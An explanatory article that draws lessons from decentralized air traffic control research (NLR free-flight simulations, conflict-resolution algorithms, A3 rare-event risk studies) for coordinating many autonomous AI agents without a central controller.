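# Coordinating many autonomous AI agents without central control: lessons from decentralized airspace

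## Central and decentralized control, among aircraft and among AI agents

In decentralized coordination, many participants choose their own actions and keep out of each other's way by using local information, shared rules or messages to one another. Under central control, one person or program decides what every participant does. Road traffic is mostly decentralized, while air traffic is mostly under central control. In the airspace that airliners use, a controller on the ground tells each crew how high to fly and where to turn. For about thirty years, aviation researchers have also studied aircraft that keep themselves apart. Airliners already carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which advises the crew to climb or descend when the controller has failed to keep aircraft apart.

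People who build software now face the same choice. An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. In 2026 it is usually a language model with access to tools such as a code editor or a web browser. Many agents run at once, some in teams and some for unrelated owners, and often nobody directs each step. Their builders need to know when coordination without a central controller stays safe, and which rules, identities and services the agents still have to share. Aviation has a long record on both questions, but understanding it requires knowing how ordinary controlled airspace works.

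### How controlled airspace works

Air traffic services divide the sky into sectors. In each sector, a single controller, sometimes working with a planner, is responsible for keeping the aircraft apart. *Free Flight with Airborne Separation Assurance* (Hoekstra, 2002) describes how an airline requests the whole route before departure and a ground network sends the details to every controller whose sector the flight will cross. At each sector boundary, one controller hands the aircraft off and the crew reports in to the next. The crew must ask the controller for a shorter route or a more economical altitude.

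The crew receives a clearance in reply. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates US aviation and runs its air traffic control. The FAA's *Section 4. ATC Clearances and Aircraft Separation*, part of its manual for pilots, describes a clearance as an authorization to proceed under specified conditions, intended to prevent collisions between known aircraft. Pilots read back altitudes and headings so that either side can catch a misheard number. They may not depart from a clearance without an amended one, except in an emergency or to follow TCAS advice, and then they must tell the controller as soon as possible. Even so, US regulations make the pilot in command the "final authority" on the operation of the aircraft, and a pilot may refuse a clearance. In clear weather, aircraft flying by eye may cross the same airspace without the controller's knowledge. The clearance does not account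 for these aircraft, so the pilot is responsible for avoiding them.

Controllers must keep aircraft apart by a separation minimum, the smallest distance the rules permit between two aircraft. En route, it is typically 5 nautical miles (about 9 kilometres) horizontally or 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) vertically, and either is enough. The horizontal minimum depends on how well the controller can track the aircraft. In the FAA's *Chapter 5. Radar*, the en-route minimum is 5 miles below 60,000 feet, 10 miles from there up, and 3 miles in certain lower areas close to a radar. Hoekstra gave the spacing between parallel tracks over the Atlantic, where there was no radar, as 60 nautical miles.

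In aviation, a conflict is a predicted breach of the separation minimum, and a loss of separation is the breach itself. A busy controller deals with conflicts all day but should never see a loss of separation.

### Three layers of protection

Separation by a controller is the middle of three layers. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, set them out in an operational concept it presented to a conference in 2003. The concept describes a future system, but the layers also fit the present one.

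The outermost layer is planning, which ICAO calls strategic conflict management. Planners design the routes, match the number of flights to what each piece of airspace can handle, and put the traffic in order, mostly before take-off. In Europe, an international body called EUROCONTROL does much of this work. EUROCONTROL estimated in its *Flash Briefing* (2026) for the week to 5 July that its bad-weather procedures had saved about 1.05 million minutes of delay since the start of May by changing just over 4,100 flights.

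Some flights still converge after planning, so a second layer, separation provision, keeps them apart. It is a loop: detect the conflict from current positions and predicted paths, choose a solution, communicate it, and monitor the aircraft until they are clear. ICAO insists that the party responsible for the loop, which it calls the separator, be known without doubt before the loop starts. The separator can be a ground service or the aircraft itself, and either can delegate the role to the other temporarily, with a known end point. ICAO calls it self-separation when the aircraft is the separator. In the system ICAO envisioned in 2003, self-separation was the default, and a ground service would step in only where safety or the system's design required it. Controllers still separate flights operating under instrument rules.

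Collision avoidance, which includes TCAS, comes last and has to act once separation has broken down. ICAO wants it to be independent of the method of separation but compatible with it, and does not count it when calculating whether that method is safe enough. A designer therefore cannot justify a weaker method of separation by pointing to the collision avoidance equipment on board.

### The controller as safeguard and bottleneck

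Good controllers act long before a conflict becomes urgent, so they rarely have to rescue anyone. In Hoekstra's example, two aircraft are on the same airway, and the controller puts them at different altitudes even though neither will overtake the other, so that nobody has to monitor them. The crews could not easily arrange this themselves, because each sees only its own flight plan, while the controller sees the whole sector.

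The same habit shows how scarce the controller's attention is. One of the two aircraft flies at an altitude that burns more fuel so that the controller has one less thing to watch. Controllers give instructions by voice, one at a time. In its manual, the FAA warns pilots that controllers don't have time to explain an instruction. A pilot who wants the reason can write or telephone afterwards.

An older FAA table set the number of aircraft that should trigger an alert in a sector: 5 if the sector took three minutes to cross, 10 if it took six, and never more than 18, however large the sector. That works out at about 36 seconds of a controller's attention for each aircraft. The FAA replaced the table with a workload model around 2019 and explained the change in *Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters*. Under the current rules, in the FAA's *Section 9. Monitor Alert Parameter*, staff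 compare each sector's threshold with expected traffic, preferably one and a half to two and a half hours ahead. Part of the planning layer's job is therefore to protect controllers from overload.

Smaller sectors help only up to a point. Hoekstra warned that they could shrink to the size of stamps, leaving controllers to spend their effort handing aircraft to each other. Hoekstra was arguing for self-separation and had a reason to stress the problem, but recent European figures show that it is real. EUROCONTROL's *Preparing European aviation for busy summer traffic 2026* (2026) reports that en-route flow restrictions delayed flights in 2025 by an average of 1.67 minutes, across 11.1 million flights, and that the main causes were control capacity, weather and staffing. Euronews (2025) quoted a report that attributed the lack of capacity largely to a shortage of controllers. Hiring would ease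 that shortage, so the delays alone do not justify doing without controllers.

A controller also depends on the radio. During an eight-hour outage on 4 January 2026, static filled the radio frequencies over Greece, controllers lost contact with most aircraft, and the authorities cleared the airspace. Investigators partly blamed outdated communications systems, according to Reuters' *Greek airspace blackout linked to old systems, not cyberattack, report says* (2026).

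### How AI agents work together

People deploy AI agents in two different settings. In one, a single owner runs a team. Several leading AI companies offer coding teams in which a user coordinates several copies of a language model on one project (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, 2026). In the other setting, agents with different owners meet in a shared place such as a market. For example, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov entered their own agents in Foresight Arena, an open benchmark where forecasting agents predict real events (*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026).

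A team of agents can be organized in three basic ways. The agents can work independently, without exchanging messages, as when several answer the same question and a program takes the majority vote. In an orchestrated team, one agent, the orchestrator, assigns the work and checks or combines the results. In a peer-to-peer team, the agents pick their own tasks and message each other to sort out overlaps.

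Mieczkowski and colleagues describe the trade-off in terms from distributed computing, the study of many machines working on one job. An orchestrator keeps communication to a few channels and can make sure that only one agent changes a shared file at a time, but with fixed assignments one slow agent holds up all the others. Agents working as peers can take over a slow agent's work, but they send more messages and sometimes overwrite each other's files. Programmers also call such an overwrite a conflict, although in aviation the word refers to a clash that is predicted and has not yet happened. In experiments with teams of up to five agents, both arrangements had these problems.

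A group of agents can have an orchestrator only if someone has the authority to appoint one. When two companies' agents bargain with each other, usually no one has that authority, so coordination between the companies tends to be peer to peer, even when each company orchestrates its own agents. Airspace is organized similarly, with one controller deciding within each sector and neighbouring controllers dealing with each other as equals.

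### What "central" can mean

Even controlled airspace has no single controller for everything. People still reasonably call its control central, because "central" can mean at least five separate things.

| What is central | In controlled airspace | Among AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| One decision maker | The controller, within a sector | An orchestrator |
| One set of rules | Separation minima, clearance procedures | A protocol that every agent follows |
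| One registry of identities | Call signs and transponder codes | A list of agents and their owners |
| One shared picture of the situation | The radar display | A common task list or file store |
| One authority that can stop everything | The FAA, which can halt all departures | An operator who can cut off every agent's access |

A system can lack a central decision-maker and still have common rules, shared information and central limits on traffic. The free-flight proposal that Hoekstra studied comes close to this. Each crew chooses its own path, but all crews follow the same two rules, every aircraft broadcasts its identity, position and velocity, and planners on the ground still limit how much traffic enters the airspace. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov divide a similar system of AI agents in much the same way. They put the information available to the agents in one layer and coordination in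 another. Within coordination, they list the participants, the permitted message routes and the distribution of authority separately, so an engineer can change who decides without changing the rest.

These central functions can also fail one at a time. On 13 November 2026 a network overload disrupted communications and radar feeds at 17 regional control centres in the United States (Lacsina, *US flight shutdown*, 2026), so some controllers lost part of the shared picture and their means of giving instructions. The FAA could still ground flights nationwide, and did so without ordering aircraft already in the air to land at once (Funk, *Flights halted at airports across US*, 2026). It suspended departures for more than four hours (Bishnu J, *Air traffic communication failure triggers nationwide US flight halt*, 2026). The head of the FAA attributed the failure to a badly installed router combined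 with a flaw in a fibre-optic line (MPR News, *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router*, 2026). One central service broke down and another contained the danger, but thousands of flights were cancelled (PBS News, *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover*, 2026).

### Implicit and explicit coordination

Participants who have no common decision maker need another way to coordinate their actions. In implicit coordination, they all follow the same rule without exchanging messages, as drivers do when they pass each other safely by keeping to the right. In explicit coordination, they exchange messages about what each will do. Hoekstra's free-flight design relies on implicit coordination, while TCAS units on two converging aircraft send each other messages so that one climbs and the other descends.

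Controllers use both, and an FAA rule about sector boundaries shows the trade-off. Where the minimum separation is 5 miles and two neighbouring controllers have not spoken, each must keep aircraft at least 2.5 miles from their shared boundary. This keeps aircraft on opposite sides at least 5 miles apart, even though neither controller knows what the other is doing. The rule works when the telephone is dead, but it leaves the strip along the boundary unused. The controllers can use that strip if they speak to each other, but this takes time and a working line, and both must understand the same thing by what was said.

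Conversation can also stall, as when two polite people at a door each insist that the other go first. A tie-break rule, fixed in advance, resolves this by determining who yields when both make the same choice. Explicit coordination therefore tends to rely on an implicit rule that all participants must have adopted before they meet.

### How far the comparison with aircraft goes

Aircraft are a useful comparison because coordinating them already involves the same difficulties as coordinating AI agents. Competing companies operate them in a shared space, each crew sees only part of the situation, and many things happen at once.

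Aircraft and AI agents differ most in the messages they exchange. A TCAS unit sends a few fixed signals, each with one meaning. Language-model agents mostly write to each other in ordinary sentences, and Nechepurenko and Shuvalov point out that the meaning can drift from one exchange to the next without an obvious error at any step. The same agent may also answer the same message differently at different times. Mieczkowski and colleagues acknowledge both differences in their own comparison of language-model agents with computer networks, where engineers can usually predict how a machine will fail. They keep the comparison because, they argue, the places where it fails show what new theory has to explain. The same reasoning seems to apply to the comparison with aircraft, provided that nobody applies aviation's safety figures to AI agents along with its designs.

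No aircraft crew gains from a collision, but an agent buying for one owner may benefit by taking what another owner's agent was trying to buy. On the other hand, most software agents can stop and wait, while an aircraft has to keep flying. Aviation also has an agreed measure of "too close", five miles or a thousand feet, but there is no such number for two coding agents working on neighbouring parts of the same program.

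## Free flight: aircraft that keep themselves apart in simulation

In October 1995 RTCA, an American aviation standards body, proposed giving aircraft much more freedom from controllers. RTCA's *Task Force 3 Final Report on Free Flight Implementation* (1995) defined free flight as flying under instrument rules while choosing one's own path and speed in real time. FlightGlobal reported that crews would still file flight plans, but controllers would use them to manage traffic flow and no longer to separate aircraft. According to the FAA's *Free Flight*, a brochure from the same period, flights would be restricted only to keep aircraft apart, avoid overloading an airport, keep aircraft out of reserved airspace, or ensure safety.

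Those grounds left controllers a good deal of power. *Free Flight Initiatives*, a 1998 report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, stated that controllers would keep the final decision. From 1997, Jacco Hoekstra and other researchers at the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory (NLR) worked with NASA and the Dutch aviation authority to study a more complete form of free flight, in which nobody on the ground separates aircraft in upper airspace.

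Ballin, Hoekstra and colleagues report in *NASA Langley and NLR Research of Distributed Air/Ground Traffic Management* that experts consulted by the US National Research Council on the RTCA proposal concluded that safely distributing responsibility for traffic would be very difficult, if not impossible. Other researchers had found the opposite. Nobody had yet described free flight in enough detail to settle the disagreement, so NLR first had to design it.

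### Detecting a conflict

In NLR's design, each aircraft carries a computer, the Airborne Separation Assurance System (ASAS), which receives the position and velocity that other aircraft broadcast about once a second. It extends every path in a straight line and checks whether another aircraft will come within both 5 miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. The protected zone around each aircraft is therefore shaped like a coin, about thirty times as wide as it is high.

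To find the moment when two aircraft will be closest horizontally, the computer needs only their relative position, dx, and their relative velocity, dv:

t = −(dx · dv) / (dv · dv)

The dot means multiplying the matching components of two vectors and adding the results. When the aircraft are converging, dx · dv is negative, so t is positive and the closest approach is still to come. The computer then works out when the pair will be too close horizontally and when they will be too close vertically. If those periods overlap within the next five minutes, it alerts the crew.

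Hoekstra settled on a look-ahead time of five minutes by trial. Looking further ahead added little and could lead to needless manoeuvres. With much less than three minutes' warning, two aircraft meeting head-on at cruising speed would have to turn too sharply for passengers' comfort. The display shows a conflict in amber when the loss of separation is three to five minutes away, and in red when it is closer.

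### Resolving it without a message

NLR compared several ways to choose an avoidance manoeuvre, including altitude steps of the kind TCAS advises. It picked a method that Martin Eby had published in 1994 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory. His paper, *A Self-Organizational Approach for Resolving Air Traffic Conflicts*, starts from an analogy in which aircraft are positive electric charges that repel each other and each destination is a negative charge that attracts them.

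Taken literally, the analogy fails. Two charges that approach each other fast get closer before they turn away than two that approach slowly, whereas aircraft need the same five miles at any speed. Eby therefore let only aircraft in a predicted conflict repel each other, and applied the repulsion to their future positions. NLR made a further change by predicting those positions from each aircraft's current track, where Eby had used its intended route. The result is known as the modified voltage potential method. For each conflict, the computer on board takes these steps:

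1. Project both aircraft forward to the moment of closest approach.
2. Draw a line from the other aircraft's predicted position to its own.
3. Measure how much further along that line its own aircraft would have to be to leave the other's protected zone. This distance, with its direction, is the avoidance vector.
4. Divide the avoidance vector by the time left, which gives a velocity to add to the present one. The sum is the advised heading and speed.
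5. If there are several conflicts at once, add their avoidance vectors together.

A similar calculation in the vertical plane gives an advised rate of climb or descent, and the crew may choose either solution.

Each computer calculates its avoidance maneuver as if the other aircraft will do nothing. Both computers work from the same geometry, so their avoidance vectors point in opposite directions and the aircraft coordinate implicitly. As both crews begin to turn, the predicted gap widens, and the alert clears when each has completed about half the maneuver its computer first advised.

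### A worked example

Suppose two aircraft at the same altitude are flying towards each other, each at 480 knots (nautical miles per hour). They are 64 miles apart along their direction of travel, and their tracks are 2 miles apart. They close at 960 knots, or 16 miles a minute. In miles and minutes, dx is (64, 2) and dv is (−16, 0). Then dx · dv is −1,024 and dv · dv is 256, so the closest approach will come in 4 minutes. The aircraft would then be 2 miles apart, 3 miles less than the minimum.

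To move 3 miles sideways in 4 minutes, an aircraft needs a sideways speed of 45 knots. At 480 knots, that takes a turn of about 5.4 degrees. If both crews act, each aircraft has to move only 1.5 miles sideways, which takes a turn of about 2.7 degrees. One of them could also solve the conflict by climbing at about 250 feet a minute. These figures fit the typical manoeuvres in NLR's simulations, which Ballin and colleagues put at a few degrees of heading or about 200 feet a minute, too gentle to bother passengers.

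Delay makes the manoeuvre larger. A crew acting alone with only two minutes left would have to turn about 10.6 degrees.

The calculation is slightly approximate, because an aircraft heading for the edge of the zone still clips it a little on the way. Maas, Sunil and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of Swarming on a Voltage Potential-Based Conflict Resolution Algorithm*, give a correction that adds less than a hundredth of a mile in this example. They also enlarge the protected zone by 5 percent as a margin.

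If the tracks were not offset at all, the method could not work, because the line between the two predicted positions would have no length and therefore no direction. NLR added a tie-break rule that both aircraft turn right when they are on an exact head-on course at the same altitude. Hoekstra thought this case was mostly theoretical, since small errors in real positions soon produce an offset, but he kept the rule because rounding in a computer could still create an exact head-on course.

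### Rules in place of flight plans

Straight-line prediction goes wrong when aircraft turn or level off. It can give a false alert when a climbing aircraft is about to level off 1,000 feet below another, or a late one when an aircraft on a parallel course turns across another's path. In NLR's first simulator trials, crews who received such sudden alerts often radioed the other crew to ask what they were going to do.

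The usual remedy would be for aircraft to broadcast their intentions as well as their present state. Hoekstra considered broadcasting the autopilot settings, the next turning point, or the whole flight plan. Each allows better predictions only while the crew keeps to the stated intention. The flight plan in an aircraft's computer is accurate only when the autopilot is steering by it, and an altitude dialled into the autopilot may be just a reminder. Whole flight plans also use more radio capacity, and flight computers from different manufacturers may not be compatible.

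NLR began without any of this, to find out how well aircraft could keep apart using only position and velocity. After the first trials it added a display called predictive ASAS, which uses amber and red bands on the heading, speed and vertical speed scales to mark manoeuvres the crew must not make. For example, an aircraft flying level has no conflict with another that is 3,000 feet higher and will pass directly overhead in three minutes. But if the lower aircraft climbs at between about 670 and 1,330 feet a minute, it will be within 1,000 feet of the other's altitude when they meet, so the display marks that range of climb rates.

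The bands let crews follow two rules, which Hoekstra calls rules of the sky. Under the resolution rule, once the computer predicts a conflict within five minutes, a crew must resolve it if it can and must not manoeuvre in a way that reduces the predicted closest distance. The prevention rule forbids a crew to start any manoeuvre that would create a conflict within five minutes. A crew may break either rule to avoid a more urgent danger, such as a mountain, and then the other crew must resolve the conflict.

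The prevention rule replaces flight plans. A crew no longer has to know whether its neighbour intends to turn, because the neighbour is not allowed to turn if that would cause a conflict. The rule also takes away some of the crew's freedom. An aircraft climbing to a level just below another aircraft has to climb more gently or change direction, even if its crew always intended to level off in time.

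The bands also help crews return to their route after avoiding a conflict, which the avoidance method does not handle. Valenti Clari, Ruigrok and colleagues (2002), in *Research Flight Simulation of Future Autonomous Aircraft Operations*, report that simulator trials showed how important it is for crews to know whether they can safely turn back. The bands showed them this directly. In the second round of trials, crews also saw the bands approaching their current heading and changed course before any alert sounded. Hoekstra concluded that aircraft could fly safely without exchanging flight plans, though he thought exchanging them might still make traffic more efficient.

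### Airline crews in the simulator

When NLR simulated direct routes at the traffic density of Western Europe in the late 1990s, each aircraft met a conflict only about once an hour. That was too few for an experiment on workload, so the team tripled the traffic and then tripled the conflict rate again, to nine an hour.

The first experiment combined three traffic densities, three ways for the autopilot to carry out the manoeuvre, and normal or abnormal conditions, for a total of 18 combinations. Hoekstra reports that 18 airline pilots took part. Sheppard, in *Flight International*, describes eight crews who each made 18 flights of 20 minutes. At nine conflicts an hour, a crew would meet about three per flight. Each crew spent two days in the simulator, including half a day of training.

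The researchers tried to overload the pilots but failed. The first crew to finish flying in triple density said the system was fine, but asked what would happen when it got busy. Ronald van Gent, the project leader, told Sheppard that the team had expected workload to increase dramatically.

Pilots rated their mental effort on a scale from 0 to 150. At ordinary density, the average was very close to 27, the rating earlier experiments had found for cruising under normal air traffic control. In the final half-day, after the crews had had some practice, the average was 27. The pilots attributed this to seeing the traffic on a screen instead of having to build a mental picture of it from the radio, as they do under a controller.

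Workload rose with density, and the effect was statistically clear, so the match with normal control holds at ordinary density but not at triple density. Even at triple density, pilots rated the concept above 3 on a five-point scale where 3 means acceptable. They judged it about as safe as controlled flight at ordinary density. These ratings are pilots' opinions after two days, and they provide little evidence about accidents that might happen once in many years.

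Controllers in the same set-up gave up when traffic rose above twice the normal density. Hoekstra contrasts this with runs at more than ten times normal density in which the cockpit workload stayed manageable, though he notes that these were not a full experiment with a group of pilots. The comparison is also unequal because a crew solves only its own conflicts, while a controller has to solve everyone's. Hoekstra uses this difference to argue for free flight. Each aircraft that enters the airspace brings two more people to solve conflicts, so the capacity to solve them grows with the traffic.

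The results were worse closer to the airport. In a further experiment, crews were responsible for keeping their aircraft apart during descent and arrival, and a controller decided only the order of landing. Ballin and colleagues report that crews occasionally failed to keep the minimum distance when aircraft had to merge into one stream. Performance in merging did not improve with practice, although some pilots thought more training would fix the problem. Perhaps a method that works by moving aircraft apart is poorly suited to merging them. Ballin and colleagues concluded that busy airspace around airports would need better tools, or that controllers should continue to manage it.

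### Circles, walls and noise

Critics of free flight often pointed to situations that seemed to need somebody in charge. NLR simulated two extreme ones and disabled vertical manoeuvres to make them harder.

In the "superconflict", eight aircraft spaced around a circle all fly toward its centre. A controller would have to give eight crews instructions at nearly the same time. With the modified voltage potential method, each aircraft shifted its course slightly, and all eight passed without breaking the five-mile minimum separation. The method also worked with sixteen aircraft.

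In the "wall", a row of aircraft flies side by side at exactly the minimum spacing of 5 miles, and a single aircraft approaches from the front. It needs 5 miles on each side, so at first it cannot pass through. As it approaches, the nearest aircraft move outwards, their neighbours move in response, and the movement spreads along the row until a wide enough gap opens. Ballin and colleagues argue that a priority system, in which one aircraft of each pair must do all the avoiding, would not have produced this solution.

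Both results are impressive, but the researchers chose the geometries. Eby had tried the original method on fifty randomly generated problems, each with eight aircraft crossing a square 24 miles wide, timed to reach the midpoints of their paths at once. Separation improved dramatically, but many of the 1,400 pairs of aircraft (28 per problem) passed slightly closer than 5 miles, and a few came as close as 70 or 80 percent of that distance. Eby intended the method for computers on the ground, so controllers could check and adjust the solutions before sending them out. In NLR's version, the aircraft fly the solution as it develops, without anyone checking it as a whole.

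Maas and colleagues, including Hoekstra, later tested the method in random traffic of up to 350 aircraft an hour. It produced fewer total conflicts than no avoidance, and the relative reduction grew as traffic became heavier. They had expected more conflicts, because aircraft that take detours stay in the air longer and may come into conflict with others. Their best explanation for the reduction is that the repulsion spreads aircraft into airspace that would otherwise be empty.

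They also tried to improve the method by adding rules from bird flocking, so that each aircraft matched its neighbours' direction and speed and stayed near them. In ideal conditions this made things worse, because aligning with neighbours created many new conflicts. With the plain method, breaches of the minimum separation became more frequent when the researchers added turbulence, errors in measured position and one-second gaps between broadcasts. The method uses the smallest manoeuvre that avoids a conflict, which leaves little margin when the data are slightly wrong.

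### Mixing equipped and unequipped aircraft

In all the trials so far, every aircraft carried the new system. In practice, some aircraft would have it years before others, and the FAA's brochure had promised that nobody would have to buy it. NLR's second simulator experiment therefore included controllers to handle the unequipped aircraft, and a ground station that broadcast their positions so that equipped crews could see them. Ruigrok, van Gent and Hoekstra (1999), in *The Transition Towards Free Flight*, explain that all three arrangements they tested were meant to give an airline some benefit as soon as it equipped an aircraft.

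Under the flight-level split, only equipped aircraft may fly above a certain altitude, with a buffer layer between them and the controlled traffic below. Flying high saves fuel, so airlines have a reason to equip their aircraft, and the authorities could lower the boundary as more of them did. Under the protected airways scheme, unequipped aircraft stay on the existing routes. Equipped aircraft may leave these routes to take shortcuts, and may cross them when doing so causes no conflict.

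In the full mix, all aircraft fly direct. Controllers look eight minutes ahead for conflicts involving unequipped aircraft, while equipped aircraft look only five minutes ahead. A controller should therefore see a conflict three minutes before the equipped crew does and move the unequipped aircraft out of the way. In practice, this gives the equipped aircraft the right of way without anyone sending a message about priority. If the controller misses the conflict, the equipped crew still has five minutes to solve it.

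Pilots reported the lowest workload in the full mix, although the statistical evidence was weak (p < 0.097). Controllers reported that their workload was highest there, because they had to separate aircraft that no longer followed fixed routes. Hoekstra remarks that the problem seemed to shift between air and ground depending on the arrangement, and no arrangement was clearly best.

### Does danger require two failures?

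Hoekstra's strongest safety argument came from the runs with abnormal conditions. The team switched off conflict detection in one aircraft to see how the crew would cope. This had little effect, because the other aircraft was already operating as if it had to resolve the conflict alone, and it resolved it. A dangerous situation required detection to fail in both of two converging aircraft. When a controller's radar screen fails, by contrast, every pair of converging aircraft in the sector is in danger at once.

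The argument holds for the failure that NLR tested, in which one unit stops working and the other is sound. How much protection having two units gives in general depends on whether their failures are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that each unit's detection fails in one encounter out of a thousand. If the failures are independent, both units fail once in a million encounters. If a shared programming error also disables both units once in 100,000 encounters, double failures become eleven times as frequent, and making each unit more reliable on its own barely helps.

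Aircraft could share errors because the method works only if they all follow the same rule. The easiest way to ensure this is to install the same software on every aircraft, but then they would all have the same mistakes. If two manufacturers instead wrote separate programs for the same rule, the manoeuvres would stay compatible and a common programming error would be less likely, although a flaw in the rule itself would still affect every aircraft.

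The aircraft also depend on each other's broadcasts. An aircraft whose transmitter fails can still detect the others and avoid them, so one safeguard still works. A wrong position is worse because it defeats both safeguards. If an aircraft's navigation equipment places it ten miles from where it really is, its own computer and everyone else's use the false position, and only a separate system such as TCAS, or a crew looking out of the window, can prevent a collision. If many aircraft rely on the same satellite signals for their positions, a fault in those signals could affect all of them at once.

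NLR had a risk model as well as simulator runs, and Sheppard reports that the team concluded free flight was "at least as safe" as the existing system. Hoekstra was more careful in his summary, writing that free flight's actual safety was hard to determine while so much of the technology was unspecified. A later set of slides, NLR's *Overview Airborne Separation Assurance*, admits "many shortcuts" and claims only that free flight is feasible for cruising aircraft, at certain high densities and with a particular display. Sunil writes in *Analyzing and Modeling Capacity for Decentralized Air Traffic Control* that more than two decades of research have not led to self-separation in service.

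The simulations also left out differences in the participants' goals. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) warned that the parts of such a system may differ in their goals as well as in their information and authority. NLR gave crews more information and authority, but they were volunteers in an experiment and had no fuel costs to consider. In service, a crew might notice that if they wait, the other aircraft will resolve the whole conflict. NLR's slides list priority rules, which name one aircraft to give way, as "less prone to gaming" than the cooperative method. From the outside, a crew that waits looks the same as one whose detector has failed. If both crews wait, neither aircraft gives way, and because the same incentive acts on both, this double failure is much more likely than two independent faults.

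## Testing self-separation against rare failures in crowded sky

According to Sheppard, the crews in NLR's first simulator experiment flew for 48 hours in total. Researchers can learn from 48 hours of flight whether crews cope with free flight, but almost nothing about mid-air collisions, which are so rare that ICAO sets its safety target in fatal accidents per billion flight hours.

A computer can simulate the pilots too, and run much faster than real time. In Monte Carlo simulation, the program draws errors, delays and breakdowns at random, runs the traffic many times, and divides the number of collisions by the number of flight hours. If the true rate is one per billion hours, the program must simulate a billion flight hours on average to produce one collision. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than that, it must simulate about three billion hours without a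 collision.

In Blom and Bakker's (2011) *Final Report on Accident Risk Assessment of the A3 operation*, two workstations took 31 hours to complete 110,000 simulated runs of crowded traffic. Each run measured eight aircraft for ten minutes, for a total of about 147,000 flight hours. At that pace, simulating a billion flight hours would take 24 years.

### Reaching a rare accident in stages

Blom and Bakker, who worked at NLR, therefore used rare-event Monte Carlo simulation. It relies on the fact that two aircraft cannot collide without first passing through every larger distance. The probability of a collision is then a product of much larger probabilities:

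P(collision) = P(within d₁) × P(within d₂, given within d₁) × … × P(collision, given within dₖ)

Here d₁, d₂ and so on are shrinking distances between the aircraft. The program estimates one factor at a time:

1. Start thousands of runs with different random errors, and choose d₁ so that somewhere between one run in ten and one in a hundred gets that close.
2. Record the fraction that does, save the complete state of those runs at that moment, and drop the rest.
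3. Copy the saved states to make up the numbers again, and continue each copy with fresh random events towards d₂.
4. Repeat down to a collision, then multiply the fractions.

If one run in a hundred gets through each of five stages, the probability of getting through all five is one in ten billion, but no single stage requires simulating an event rarer than one in a hundred.

Mathematicians have proved that the estimate converges on the true probability, provided the saved state contains everything that affects what happens next. Positions and speeds are not enough, so Blom and Bakker's model also tracks each simulated pilot's current task, which tasks the pilot still has in mind, and whether the pilot is working steadily or hurrying and making more mistakes. With eight aircraft, the model has 323 linked parts.

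The method is good at following trouble that builds up gradually, but it will probably miss a breakdown that exists from the start in only one run out of a million. The starting runs are unlikely to include such a breakdown, and copying them cannot add it.

### Why the Mediterranean design fell short

Pilots had handled Hoekstra's approach comfortably in the simulator, and researchers had developed it into full procedures for traffic over the Mediterranean, called Autonomous Mediterranean Free Flight. But in a risk simulation published in 2009, Blom and others found that these procedures could not safely handle heavy traffic. Crews solved conflicts one at a time, without agreeing who would do what. Blom and Bakker explain that in heavy traffic this tended to create almost as many conflicts as it solved. When many aircraft were close together, crews could run out of time before any attempt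 produced an arrangement that suited them all.

This seems to clash with the later finding by Maas and colleagues that the voltage potential method reduced the total number of conflicts, and reduced it more as traffic grew. Both can be true, because a method can lower the average number of conflicts and still fail in the few encounters where many aircraft crowd together, and the collision risk depends on those few.

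### A planning layer above the tactical one

Meanwhile, the European Union was funding a project called iFly, which NLR coordinated from 2007 to 2011. Blom and Klompstra (2011), in *iFly Publishable Final Activity Report*, describe two schools of thought in the field. One held that aircraft could safely keep themselves apart in traffic much denser than it was then, and the other that they could not do so over Europe. Neither school knew at what density self-separation would become unsafe, so iFly set out to find that density.

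The project's design, Autonomous Aircraft Advanced (A3), adds a planning layer to the tactical avoidance of the earlier designs. Every aircraft broadcasts its intended route as well as its position and velocity. Its computer checks the next ten minutes for places where two planned routes come within both 5 miles and 1,000 feet of each other. The aircraft nearer its destination has priority and keeps to its plan. The other must change its plan, making the smallest turn that keeps it clear of all higher-priority aircraft for 15 minutes. If no turn of up to 60 degrees achieves this, it takes the least bad plan and broadcasts that it is "handicapped", which raises its priority so that the others must make room for it.

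A tactical layer handles conflicts that planning leaves unsolved. It looks three minutes ahead and gives no aircraft priority, so a crew whose computer detects a conflict must turn without waiting for anyone else. The computer works out which courses would lead to a conflict with any nearby aircraft and advises the smallest turn that avoids them all. Engineers call the forbidden courses and speeds velocity obstacles. NLR's coloured bands used the same idea earlier. All aircraft run the same algorithm, so their turns should be compatible without messages to coordinate them.

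At this tactical stage, the designers wanted to reduce the minimum separation from 5 miles and 1,000 feet to 3 miles and 900 feet.

### Two aircraft, eight aircraft and an endless sky

Blom and Bakker began with two aircraft flying head-on from 173 miles apart. With conflict detection switched off, about 7 percent of these encounters ended in a collision. With A3 working, about one in 5,000 brought the aircraft closer than the 3-mile minimum.

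Blom and Bakker then had eight aircraft fly across a circle towards each other, as in Hoekstra's superconflict. Each aircraft's chance of breaching the minimum separation rose to about one in 1,000. That is five times the figure for two aircraft, although each aircraft now had seven others to avoid instead of one. They ran this encounter 14 million times with random errors and equipment failures, so it is much better evidence than a demonstration that the geometry can be solved.

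For random traffic, the program simulated eight aircraft at one altitude in a square 62 miles wide. It surrounded the square with copies of itself, so an aircraft that left on one side came back in on the other. The density was about three times that of the busiest European traffic in 2005. The program gave the aircraft ten minutes to organize themselves before it began to measure. Aircraft came within 2 miles of each other at least 100,000 times less often than they breached the 3-mile minimum. No staged run brought two aircraft closer than 2 miles, even at six times the 2005 density.

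*Emergent Behaviour of Trajectory Based Operations Under Very High En-route Traffic Demand*, a later paper by Blom and Bakker, describes two further tests of A3. In one, errors of up to 60 knots in the aircraft's wind forecasts used up only about a mile of the margin. In the other, Blom and Bakker blocked the broadcasting of intended routes, which left only the tactical layer to keep aircraft apart. A long tail of close approaches then replaced the steep fall in risk, beginning at about one event in ten flight hours. Hoekstra's conclusion that aircraft could fly safely without exchanging flight plans may hold in moderate traffic, but it does not seem to hold at three times the 2005 peak.

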